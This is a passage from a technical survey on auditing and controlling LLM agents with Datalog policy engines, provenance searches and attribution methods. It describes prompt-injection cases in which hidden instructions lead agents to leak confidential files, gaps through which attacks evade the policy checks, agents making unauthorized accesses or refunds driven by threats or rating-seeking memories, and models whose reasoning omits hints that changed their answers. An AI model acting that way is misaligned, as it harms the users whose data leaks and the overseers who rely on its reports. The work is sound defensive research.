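For each proposed action, FORGE builds a small database containing facts about the action (such as the tool and its arguments), facts about the verified identity behind the request, and the part of the event graph that leads to the action. Soufflé then applies the policy's rules to this database. If the rules derive `deny`, FORGE blocks the action, even if they also derive `allow`. If they derive only `allow`, the action runs. If they derive neither, FORGE applies a default chosen by the operator.

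The refund policy needs one more rule to work with this scheme:

```
allow(A)  :- refund_call(A,O), pay(O).
```

If the default is to refuse, the agent can pay for o17 only when the engine derives `pay(o17)`. The event graph also lets the shop extend the damage proof below f2:

```
damage_report(O)  :- stored_report(E,O), depends_on(E,M),
                     customer_email(M,O).
```

The proof now contains the customer's email and its link to the model's report. The link shows that the model had the email when it entered the report, but not that the email described any damage.

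### The email example as a proof tree

Palumbo and colleagues explain their rules with an agent that a user has asked to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains hidden instructions to send internal data to a stranger. After an opening system message, v0, the run has six events:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| v1 | the user's request |
| v2 | call to read the vendor's document |
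| v3 | the document, with the hidden instructions |
| v4 | call to read an internal file |
| v5 | the file's confidential contents |
| v6 | attempted email to an outside address |

Sending email is a normal part of this agent's work, so the tool's name is not enough to tell whether v6 is safe. The policy blocks outgoing email that may depend on both untrusted input and a secret. In the notation of the refund program, it reads:

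```
t1  tainted(E)     :- untrusted_input(E).
t2  tainted(E)     :- depends_on(E,F), tainted(F).
s1  has_secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
s2  has_secret(E)  :- depends_on(E,F), has_secret(F).
d1  deny(A)        :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

Rules t2 and s2 are recursive, so both labels pass along chains of any length. The rules derive a denial for v6:

```
deny(v6)                            by d1
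├── external_send(v6)
├── tainted(v6)                     by t2
│   ├── depends_on(v6,v3)
│   └── tainted(v3)                 by t1
│       └── untrusted_input(v3)
└── has_secret(v6)                  by s2
    ├── depends_on(v6,v5)
    └── has_secret(v5)              by s1
        └── sensitive_input(v5)
```

The witness set consists of the five leaves. The proof, and therefore the witness set, would be the same even if the model had ignored the hidden instructions and had been sending the email for an innocent reason.

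The extra edges in the full event graph add more proofs. The vendor's document was already in the model's context when it made call v4, so v4 may depend on v3, and v5 depends on v4. The taint can therefore reach v6 directly, through v4, or through v4 and v5, which gives three minimal witnesses. Each further tool call between the document and the email triples the number of routes, so 20 such calls give about 3.5 billion. These routes range from a single edge to a path through every event from the document to the email. Listing all the witnesses is infeasible for a long session, but a method that searches for the shortest proof, like Soufflé's, would find the direct edge.

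### What the tests found

Palumbo and colleagues measured how well FORGE works in four settings. The models they used are all older than today's best, which affects how often the agents attempted forbidden actions but not whether the rules blocked them.

The first test resembles the email example. The hidden instructions were disguised as a mandatory compliance audit that the head of security had approved in advance. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini sent the secret file in all five trials, despite a written warning against leaking data. Under each of three FORGE configurations, nothing leaked in five trials, and the agent completed a harmless email task every time. With the rules shown above, the average time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent needed more model calls after a refusal.

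A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by tools can contain instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. The agent used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each configuration went through 97 tasks without attacks and 949 runs with attacks, five times over. The table gives the results for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

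| Protection besides the reminder | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo's count | Successful attacks, blocked calls excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

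AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent merely attempts the calls the attacker wanted, which is why the table includes the last column. Without the reminder or any other protection, 25.2% of attacks succeeded.

The two FORGE policies stopped attacks about equally well, but differed greatly in how much work the agent could still do. The first, taken from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the model has read untrusted text. The second checks individual arguments. For instance, if untrusted text is in the context, the address of an outgoing email must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record. Even under this second policy, the agent could not complete about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

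Checking arguments also produces better evidence. In Wang and colleagues' example of an agent that reads a webpage and later sends an email, a proof under the second policy can show that the recipient's address appears in the user's request. The proof can't rule out that the model copied the address from a webpage that also contained it, but the auditor may not mind, because the user did supply it.

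For a request that identifies its target only indirectly, such as "delete the largest file", the policy derives the largest file from the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. An agent that had already deleted that file could list the files again, and the next largest would then qualify. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the run has a different largest file.

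The third test is closest to the refund agent. It used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (114 tasks). Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every task four times with FORGE and four times without. In both conditions, the agents had the company's policy in plain language. With FORGE, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 improved the most on airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

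The gains came mainly where FORGE intervened. It blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task, and the success rate in those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, the success rate stayed at 84.8%. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns an explanation of what was wrong, so the agent can correct the call and continue. In the retail tasks, 24 of the blocked calls concerned where a refund would go.

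τ²-Bench grades mainly the final state of the company's database, which can hide violations along the way. Palumbo and colleagues searched the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE for breaches of two rules that the benchmark doesn't score directly. In 17 runs, the agent looked up product information before it had verified the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks. An auditor who looked only at results would have missed them.

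The fourth test used a system of five agents that looks for evidence of drug side effects. Before an agent reads drug labels from a US Food and Drug Administration database, it must get approval in its current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 trials, with at least one in every trial. With FORGE, no unauthorized access got through. FORGE blocked 40 calls, but this is a separate count that matches the first by coincidence. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, with and without FORGE.

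After a blocked call, the agent received a message with instructions to request approval repeatedly until it succeeded. A proof of permission would then contain a valid approval, but a reviewer shouldn't give that approval much weight, because the agent had instructions to keep asking.

The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the policy engine, or 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side.

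### The missing explanation for permitted actions

FORGE's published algorithm returns a trace when it blocks an action, but not when it permits one. This is reasonable for security, because the agent needs to know why a call failed. But most audits concern completed actions, such as the payment that the reviewer of order o17 is asking about.

For a policy that grants permissions, the gap is easy to close because the engine has just derived `allow` and can log the proof, as Vaughan and colleagues' kernel does. Even if logging doubled the decision time of 0.19 milliseconds, the delay would be negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. Since `deny` overrides `allow`, the log should also show that the engine checked for a denial and found none.

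A policy that only blocks actions is harder to audit. Suppose the agent in the email example never opens the internal file, and the email is sent because the policy allows actions by default. The engine derives neither `allow` nor `deny`, so the explanation has to be that `has_secret(v6)` fails. It fails only if `sensitive_input` is missing for the email and for every event the email may depend on. The email has edges from the model's entire history, so the witness set covers the whole session and contains 500 missing facts after 500 events.

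Writing out such a list for every email would be wasteful. FORGE saves its event graph to permanent storage, so a reviewer could reconstruct the list later if the company also keeps the old policy and file classifications.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design that records both accepted and declined proposals. Agents submit proposed changes to a central component, which checks each one against conditions that must always hold. If it declines a proposal, it logs the condition that the change would have broken. If it accepts, it logs the new state and a proof that all the conditions hold. In Sterling's example, one agent wants to spend $45,000 from a budget of $100,000 and another wants to spend $60,000. If each agent checks only its own spending, both may go ahead and together exceed the budget. The central component prevents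 this by deciding on one proposal at a time, which would also prevent the two simultaneous refunds that took Dee over the monthly limit.

### Coarse and fine edges

In FORGE's graph, the payment for o17 has edges from the customer's email, the delivery lookup and the approval lookup. These edges are all alike, so a reviewer can see what the model had available but not which of it mattered. The edges are coarse by design. Palumbo and colleagues note that an extra edge may block a harmless action, whereas a missing edge would hide part of the history from the policy. For an audit, though, extra edges also make the record less informative.

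Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, add finer links that they can read directly from the log:

- from a step that stores a value to a later step that reads it
- from a result that contains an identifier to a later call that uses it
- between a message and the tool calls that the model issued in it
- between a call and its result

They compared these links with the plain order of steps in 360 long runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in a document. For 96.9% of the 454 pairs of planted text and sensitive action, the route from the text to the action was shorter when following the links, typically by nine steps. For example, if an agent saves a note early in the run and reads it again just before sending an email, one link connects the save to the read, even though many steps separate them.

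In the refund agent's log, such links could connect the payment to the lookups that returned o17. If the customer's email also contains the order number, the payment might be linked to the whole email, regardless of which sentence affected the model. If the threat came in a separate message without an order number, the payment would not be linked to it, even if the threat caused the payment. Hossain and Haldar do not treat a path as evidence of causation. In their regression on the OpenAI models, how much the links shortened the route did not independently predict whether an attack succeeded.

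*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) links individual results to one another. In its example, an agent reads an application log that contains an API key, writes a summary, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Cordon records this chain and holds back outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. In a test on 45 risky workflows, Cordon caught the violation before it took effect in all 45, whereas checks modelled on existing defences caught 14.

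Such chains are most reliable when ordinary software does the processing. When a program extracts one line from a log, its code shows what the output depends on, but when a model reads ten files and writes a summary, someone has to decide which files influenced the summary. CaMeL, one of the systems that Hossain and Haldar discuss, has a trusted component write a program that handles the untrusted values in quarantine. In such a design, the program shows which values reach which tool call, but not why the component wrote that program.

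### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers and that the facts it uses accurately reflect what happened.

FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. It does not intercept network connections that a tool's code opens in other ways, and it does not check the agent's final answer. On AgentDojo, ten of 4,745 attacks still succeeded under the argument policy with the reminder. All ten aimed to make the agent recommend a hotel in its answer, which requires no tool call. The refund agent could likewise promise a customer a refund in writing, and the policy engine would have nothing to check until the agent tried to pay.

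The facts can also leave less obvious gaps. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a coding agent may publish its changes only after a security scan has passed. The agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming success, because the rule requires the word "PASS" in the scanner's own output. The rule also uses `depends_on` to check that the scan came after the changes. But the published rule doesn't check which files the scanner examined, so a proof of permission relies on the scanning tool to cover every change.

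For the refund agent, the weak point is still f2. FORGE can record that the model entered a damage report, but it can't verify that the lamp was damaged. Other policies get uncertain facts from classifiers or a second language model, and their proofs have the same weakness. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written, so if a person or a model mistranslated the shop's policy into rules, FORGE would enforce the error.

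The refund agent both enters damage reports and requests payments, so it can meet the conditions of r1 for any delivered order by entering a false report. Spera offers a way to find such combinations of abilities before an agent starts work. The shop would list what the agent can do and write a rule that an agent able to enter reports and to pay is also able to pay unfounded refunds. If the shop has forbidden that ability, the derivation shows which two permissions to separate. The shop could then change r1 to accept damage reports only from its staff or from a different agent.

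### Permission and motive

Suppose the engine intercepts every payment, all the facts are true, and the log contains a proof for each permitted action. The reviewer can then establish that the shop's rules allowed the refund and which facts the engine based its decision on, but she still doesn't know why the agent proposed it. FORGE deliberately treats the model as a black box that may attempt anything, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's reasons.

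A denied action is easier to explain than a permitted one. The model had already tried to send the email when FORGE blocked it, so the denial is why the email didn't go out. A payment happens only if the model proposes it and the engine permits it, and the proof accounts only for the permission.

The log also contains no decisions about payments the agent never proposed. Suppose two customers with broken lamps are both owed refunds, but only one threatens a bad review. If the agent refunds only that customer, the payment has a valid proof, and the engine has no payment call to check for the other order. To find such cases, the reviewer could derive `pay` for every order from the rules and compare the results with the refunds the agent made.

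## Testing which inputs a language model's judgement depended on

The damage proof for order o17 ends at the leaf f2, the damage report the model entered after reading the customer's email. An event graph can add the email below f2, but only as one of many things the model had read. To find out which sentences led to the damage report, someone has to rerun the model on altered text.

### The model call as one large step

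The simplest way to include a model call in a proof is to treat it as a single rule application with the model's whole context as its premises. For f2, the premises would be the shop's instructions, the agent's tool descriptions, the email and every earlier message in the session.

Treating every input as a dependency of the model's output is safe for tracking influence, because nothing else reaches the model during a run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each response the security labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the model's input, so one untrusted message makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted too.

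The labels can therefore only accumulate. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested how far better system design can prevent this label creep. A system's size and how its tools were allocated made a substantial difference, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

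The large step is almost useless as an explanation because the reviewer can't tell from it which parts mattered. The lineage of the refund has the same problem, since it is the entire database.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a narrower approach by Siddiqui and colleagues. They identify the messages that influence a response, then have the model regenerate it from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and can carry fewer labels. An auditor can use the same idea afterwards by looking for a small part of the input that still leads the model to the same answer.

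### Witness sets found by rerunning the model

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran turn this idea into a definition in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026). In one of their applications, journalists use a language model to extract officers' names from over 1.5 million pages of police records and need to check its answers without rereading every document.

Let T be a text, treated as a sequence of sentences, and let A = L(T,Q) be the model L's answer to a question Q about T. A part P of T consists of some of its sentences in their original order.

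- P is a verifiable provenance if L(P,Q) is equivalent to A.
- P is minimal if removing any single sentence from it changes the answer.
- P is strictly minimal if no smaller part of P gives the answer.

In Datalog without negation, the last two definitions coincide, because added facts never undo a conclusion. A language model offers no such guarantee.

For yes-or-no questions, software can compare the answers directly. For longer answers, Lin and colleagues use a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On 2,000 labelled sentence pairs, such models' judgements matched the labels about 94% of the time.

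Testing every part of a text with n sentences would take 2ⁿ model calls. Even deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours for scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, at more than 100 times the cost of the original question. The system that Lin and colleagues built, BLIP, therefore narrows the text down first:

1. It splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their apparent relevance to the question and answer.
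2. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search.
3. It goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. When many sentences remain, it tries to delete two, then four, then eight at a time for as long as the deletions succeed.
4. It repeats step 3 until a complete pass deletes nothing.

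A poor ranking makes the search more expensive but can't produce an invalid result, because BLIP checks every candidate by rerunning the model. Working from the end of the text also saves money, because consecutive prompts then start with the same words, and model providers charge less for text they have just processed.

On five sets of 500 questions, BLIP found parts that made up 3% to 11% of the text on average. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds. Every part reproduced the answer, whereas the most similar 10% of the text did so in only 49% to 78% of cases, and sentences that GPT-4o identified as support did so in 65% to 79%. In two further tests on tables, where the correct source rows were known, BLIP's results always included those rows, and for at least 96% of questions they contained nothing else.

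A part of the input that reproduces the answer may still be a bad reason for it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is when a paper was published. The title page supports the answer, but the model can also produce it from a reference list entry for a different paper from the same year. Similarly, for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, a minimal provenance is the number 3 alone, whose average is also 3. BLIP can't filter out such cases, so a person has to read the result.

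A reviewer would want to know if the model made its judgement for a bad reason, for example if the threat of a bad review were enough on its own to make it enter a damage report. Wang and colleagues' distinction between influence and support applies here. Rerunning the model shows which inputs can produce the answer, and the reviewer then judges whether they should.

### A four-sentence email

Suppose the customer wrote:

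```
e1  Order o17 came this morning.
e2  The lamp's glass shade is cracked.
e3  There are splinters of glass all over the box.
e4  If I don't get my money back, I'll leave a bad review.
```

The question is whether the customer reports damage. Suppose the model answers yes whenever the text contains e2 or e3, and no otherwise. The reviewer doesn't know this and has to find it out. Four sentences are too few to need ranking, so she starts with the deletions:

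| Call | Text | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1, e2, e3, e4 | yes | this is the answer to explain |
| 2 | e1, e2, e3 | yes | delete e4 |
| 3 | e1, e2 | yes | delete e3 |
| 4 | e1 | no | keep e2 |
| 5 | e2 | yes | delete e1 |
| 6 | nothing | no | keep e2 and stop |

Finding the minimal set {e2} takes six calls, whereas testing every combination of the email's four parts would take 16. To look for another set, she removes e2 from the email and repeats the search, which finds {e3} in three new calls. A tenth call, on e1 and e4 alone, returns no. If adding text never turned a yes into a no, she could conclude that there are no other minimal sets, much as one can when the SAT solver finds no further solution.

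BLIP can also look for several sets by repeatedly splitting the text in half and following the halves that still give the answer, though it may miss some. Searching for up to five sets raised the cost from about 1.3 times that of the original question to about 1.8 times.

A more common test, which takes less compute, is to delete each sentence from the full email in turn. The model would still output yes all four times, because e2 and e3 can each substitute for the other, so the reviewer might conclude that no sentence mattered. The same test would miss both grounds for the refund of o17.

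*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among its contributors, to handle dependence between the steps of an agent's run. For the email, one would add the sentences in every order and average the change each one makes. Either e2 or e3 is enough for the model to report damage, so each would get 0.5. They would also get 0.5 each if the model needed both. If the reviewer learned that the splinters came from a broken jar, the report would still stand in the first case but not in the second. The minimal sets distinguish the two cases, because they are {e2} and {e3} in the first and {e2, e3} in the second.

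Sentence e4, the threat, is in neither set, so it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the damage report. It could still have affected the later decision to pay. To test that, she would have to rerun the payment step with and without e4 in the context.

As with the two grounds for the refund, she still can't tell whether the model relied on e2 or e3 in the original run.

### When added text changes the answer

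Unlike a witness set in Datalog without negation, the set {e2} guarantees nothing once the text grows. The customer might have gone on to explain that the cracked shade belonged to an old lamp. Suppose the email had been:

```
g1  The lamp has a crack.
g2  Sorry, that was just a hair on the glass.
g3  Ignore my last sentence, I was looking at the other lamp.
```

A careful reader would say that this email reports damage, and would say the same of g1 alone. But no two of its sentences together report damage. With g1 and g3, this is because g3 withdraws the crack. Deleting one sentence at a time therefore stops at the full email, which is minimal but not strictly minimal, because g1 would have been enough. The model has made no mistake here, since even a perfect reader's answers would change as the text grows and people take back what they have said.

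Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if every larger part of the text that contains a provenance also gives the same answer. They tested three models, all older than today's best, by adding random sentences from the same document to a minimal provenance. On average, the answer stayed the same for 81% to 98% of the enlarged texts, depending on the model and the dataset. The paper presents these figures as shares of tasks, but the share of tasks that are strongly monotonic can't be higher than this average and is probably lower.

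Lin and colleagues' weaker condition requires only that any provenance can be extended to the full text by adding one sentence at a time without losing the answer. They found such a path in 96% to 100% of cases. They state that under this condition every minimal provenance is strictly minimal, but their proof assumes slightly more than the condition. Suppose that, in a four-sentence text, the model keeps its answer only when given sentences {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} or the full text. Each of these sets has a path to the full text, but {1, 2, 3} is minimal without being strictly minimal, because sentence 1 alone is enough. The claim would hold if there were also such a path between any two provenances where one contains the other.

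Because the model's judgement is not monotonic, a minimal set only partly explains it. The model answered yes because the email contained e2 and nothing else in the email retracted it. The condition `not fraud_hold(O)` in the payment rule also requires a fact to be absent, but there the policy names that fact. Nobody can list every sentence that would have changed the model's answer, so the reviewer should read the minimal set alongside the full email.

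The added sentences in these tests also came from ordinary documents. An agent may read text that somebody wrote to change its answer, and the measured rates don't cover such text.

### When reruns disagree

A Datalog engine returns the same result every time, but a model may not. Lin and colleagues ran each of their test questions 50 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word. On average, the most common answer made up 93% to 99% of the runs if the wording had to match exactly, and 97% to 99.8% if only the meaning had to match. Despite these high averages, the answer may change often on a few borderline texts, and an email about a dented box with an undamaged lamp could well be one of them.

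Shah attributes the variation at temperature 0 to rounding in parallel computation, which depends on how many requests a provider processes together. Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. A model run on the auditor's own computer, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, gave exactly the same output each time.

The reviewer can allow for variation by comparing rates instead of single answers. Suppose the model reports damage in 18 of 20 reruns on the full email and in 11 of 20 after she deletes one sentence. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 57. Forty calls are enough to show that the sentence matters, but too few to estimate the size of its effect precisely.

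Shah applies the same principle to whole steps of an agent's run. To test a step, the method keeps everything before it fixed, then has the same model redo the step and continue the run many times. This also generates every later step again, so an early step can seem important only because redoing it gives the agent another chance at the real decision. Shah therefore takes the cause to be the last step that still changes the outcome when redone. In one example, a support agent obeys hidden instructions to issue a refund, and the method picks out the step where the agent decides to pay rather than the tool call that makes the payment.

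Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known causes, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. A reviewer would also need simulated tools, because rerunning the refund agent with the real ones could pay Dee again.

### Tracing an action back through a run

Sometimes the model enters a damage report from its own summary of the email, not from the email. Testing only the last step would then find the summary but not the email. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) shows how misleading this can be with an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A one-step method attributes the promise mainly to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The customer's health reason and an insurance entry in a tool result, both much earlier, are the actual sources.

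Whenever attribution leads to something the model wrote, the method repeats it to trace what that text depended on, until it reaches messages from outside the model. For tool results, it goes back to the call that requested them and traces the call's arguments. The result is similar to a derivation graph, with estimated links in place of rule applications. On customer-service conversations, repeating the attribution raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attribution methods. The method follows up to three links at each of up to eight levels, so tracing long runs can take a lot of computation.

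Which sources matter also depends on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the customer's first request. For o17, "why did the model report damage?" would lead to e2 or e3, and "where did the order number come from?" would lead to e1.

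Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions and used 1,041 of them for the main test. Deleting one piece of history at a time and measuring the effect on a small open model ranked the annotated source first for 32% to 45% of questions and took about 41 model passes per question. Their method takes three passes. It calculates how sensitive the small model's preference for the actual action is to each word of the history, and gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question. The deletion tests didn't use that question, which put them at a disadvantage. A combination of three small models found the source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested. Newer models may do better.

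Neither study shows what caused the agent's behaviour. In both, language models produced the annotations used as correct answers, people only partly checked them, and the attribution usually comes from a different model than the one that acted. Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. Identifying the wrong source for a third of the questions is also a high error rate for an audit, so these methods are better suited to suggesting what to test by rerunning the agent.

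If the reviewer has access to the acting model's probabilities, she can test its sentences more directly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, calculate two scores for each sentence s in a context C and an action a:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$
$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

Drop is high if the action becomes less likely without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action at least nearly as likely as the full context does. Suppose the model reports damage with probability 0.98 on the full email, 0.97 without e2 and 0.95 on e2 alone. Drop is then 0.01, so e2 looks irrelevant, but Hold is −0.03, which is close to its maximum. If the threat e4 alone gives a probability of 0.02, its Hold is −3.9. Hold therefore detects redundant evidence that deletion misses. Qian and colleagues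 add the two scores, but an auditor should keep them separate, because Drop tests whether a sentence was necessary and Hold tests whether it was sufficient.

One of their examples also concerns an unexpected refund. A customer only asks about a late delivery, and the agent refunds the money. The attribution points to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. A proof of permission would never contain such a reason. The study covers only eight constructed cases with one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and evaluates the results mostly by reading them.

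### Uncertain facts in a derivation

Whatever led the model to f2, the report may be wrong, and a Datalog engine treats it as true. One could accept such facts only if their probability is above some threshold. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how this can fail. A policy blocks an agent from sending out text that depends on any message about a confidential client. A classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being about the client. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both count as harmless and the agent may send the text. But a single confidential message is enough to break the policy, and the probability that there is at least one depends on how the two are related:

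| Relation between the messages | Probability that at least one is confidential |
|---|---|
| the second is confidential only if the first is | 0.45 |
| independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 |
| never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

Independence is often a poor assumption. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, the second run will probably miss whatever the first missed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest probability of a violation that the individual probabilities allow, here 0.70, and compare only that figure with the threshold.

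To estimate the risk of a whole run, they build a derivation graph and attach probabilities to its base facts. In their example, an agent redacts file a, joins it with file b and sends the result to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The redacted file is sensitive only if a was sensitive and the redaction failed, so its probability of being sensitive can't exceed 0.1, the smaller of those two probabilities. The joined file is sensitive if either part is, so its probability is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the upper bound, but not if it assumed independence.

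In general, computing the exact maximum requires a probability for every combination of true and false facts, and 20 facts have more than a million combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, using semidefinite programming. This drops some constraints, so the calculated maximum may be too high but never too low.

The tests covered 197 runs of shell commands and 377 runs of tool-using agents, excluding runs too large for an exact calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, the method flagged every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the threshold and raised no false alarms. Sampling that assumed independence missed 30% of the risky shell runs and 8% of the risky agent runs, while a threshold on each fact missed 30% and 5%. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average. The tests used random probabilities and took the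 exact worst case as the correct answer, so they show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks the method would prevent.

The same reasoning works for permissions, except that the cautious figure is the lowest possible probability. Suppose the damage report (f2) is true with probability 0.6, Bo's approval is genuine with probability 0.9, Ann's delegation to Bo is valid with probability 0.8, and everything else is certain. The approval and the delegation both hold with probability at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. In the worst case, the damage report is true only when both hold, so it adds nothing. The refund is therefore permitted with probability at least 0.7, compared with 0.89 if the three facts are independent.

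Rerunning the model can't give the figure for f2, because a model can misread an email the same way every time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate error rates on examples with known answers and use the upper end of a confidence interval. If the shop checked 100 randomly chosen damage reports and found no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would still be about 3%.

The method has two limitations for a refund agent. When the relations between facts are unknown, the worst-case risk can approach 1 over a long run that combines many inputs, even if each input has a low risk. The figure is then no more useful than the label "everything". The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence the error rates, but the customer writes the email that the model interprets. An error rate measured on honest emails is weak evidence of the error rate on emails written to obtain an undeserved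 refund.

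## Reasons and rules written by the model itself

Rerunning a model on altered text takes extra model calls and someone to read the results. An organization could instead log the reasons its agent writes down as it works, though these may not be what led the model to act. Or it could have the model write rules and let a Datalog engine run them. The engine's derivations are exact, but the rules may not match what the organization intended.

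### Why a proof is faithful and a rationale may not be

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the result. A derivation that the engine logs as it runs is faithful by construction, because if the engine had used rule r2 instead of r1, the log would record r2.

A rationale is text that a model writes to explain its actions. Suppose the refund agent writes "The lamp arrived broken, so r1 applies" and then calls the payment tool. The model produced both the sentence and the call from a context that included the threat of a bad review. The sentence came first, so it may have affected the call, but the model might have made the same call without it. A rationale written after the payment can't have affected it.

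Researchers can measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or chain of thought, by editing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect of these edits varied substantially from task to task.

### Inputs that the reasoning leaves out

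Young's own experiment tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals an input that changed its answer. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

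One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text and together changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| you chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
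| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method searched the reasoning for keywords and gave the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. Its results differ most from Sonnet's in the cases involving the professor. A phrase such as "the professor believes" was enough to count as a match in the keyword search, whereas Young had asked Sonnet whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

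The lowest figure, 35.5%, may be too low. Models sometimes change an answer between runs without any hint, and if the new answer matches the hinted option, the method counts the change as a hidden influence. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, so these chance matches probably make up a larger share of the cases for this hint than for the others.

The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. Young adapted the design from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8% in Young's experiment. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The shop can't infer from either experiment how often its own agent would leave out a customer's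 threat.

Which text the shop stores also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this difference as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so they may just have kept their answers short. In either case, a log that contains only the agent's final messages would lose most of these mentions.

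*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The refund agent could similarly write that the customer threatens a bad review but that the lamp is broken anyway. A mention of the threat is a good reason to rerun the decision with the threat removed, but it doesn't show that the threat affected the outcome.

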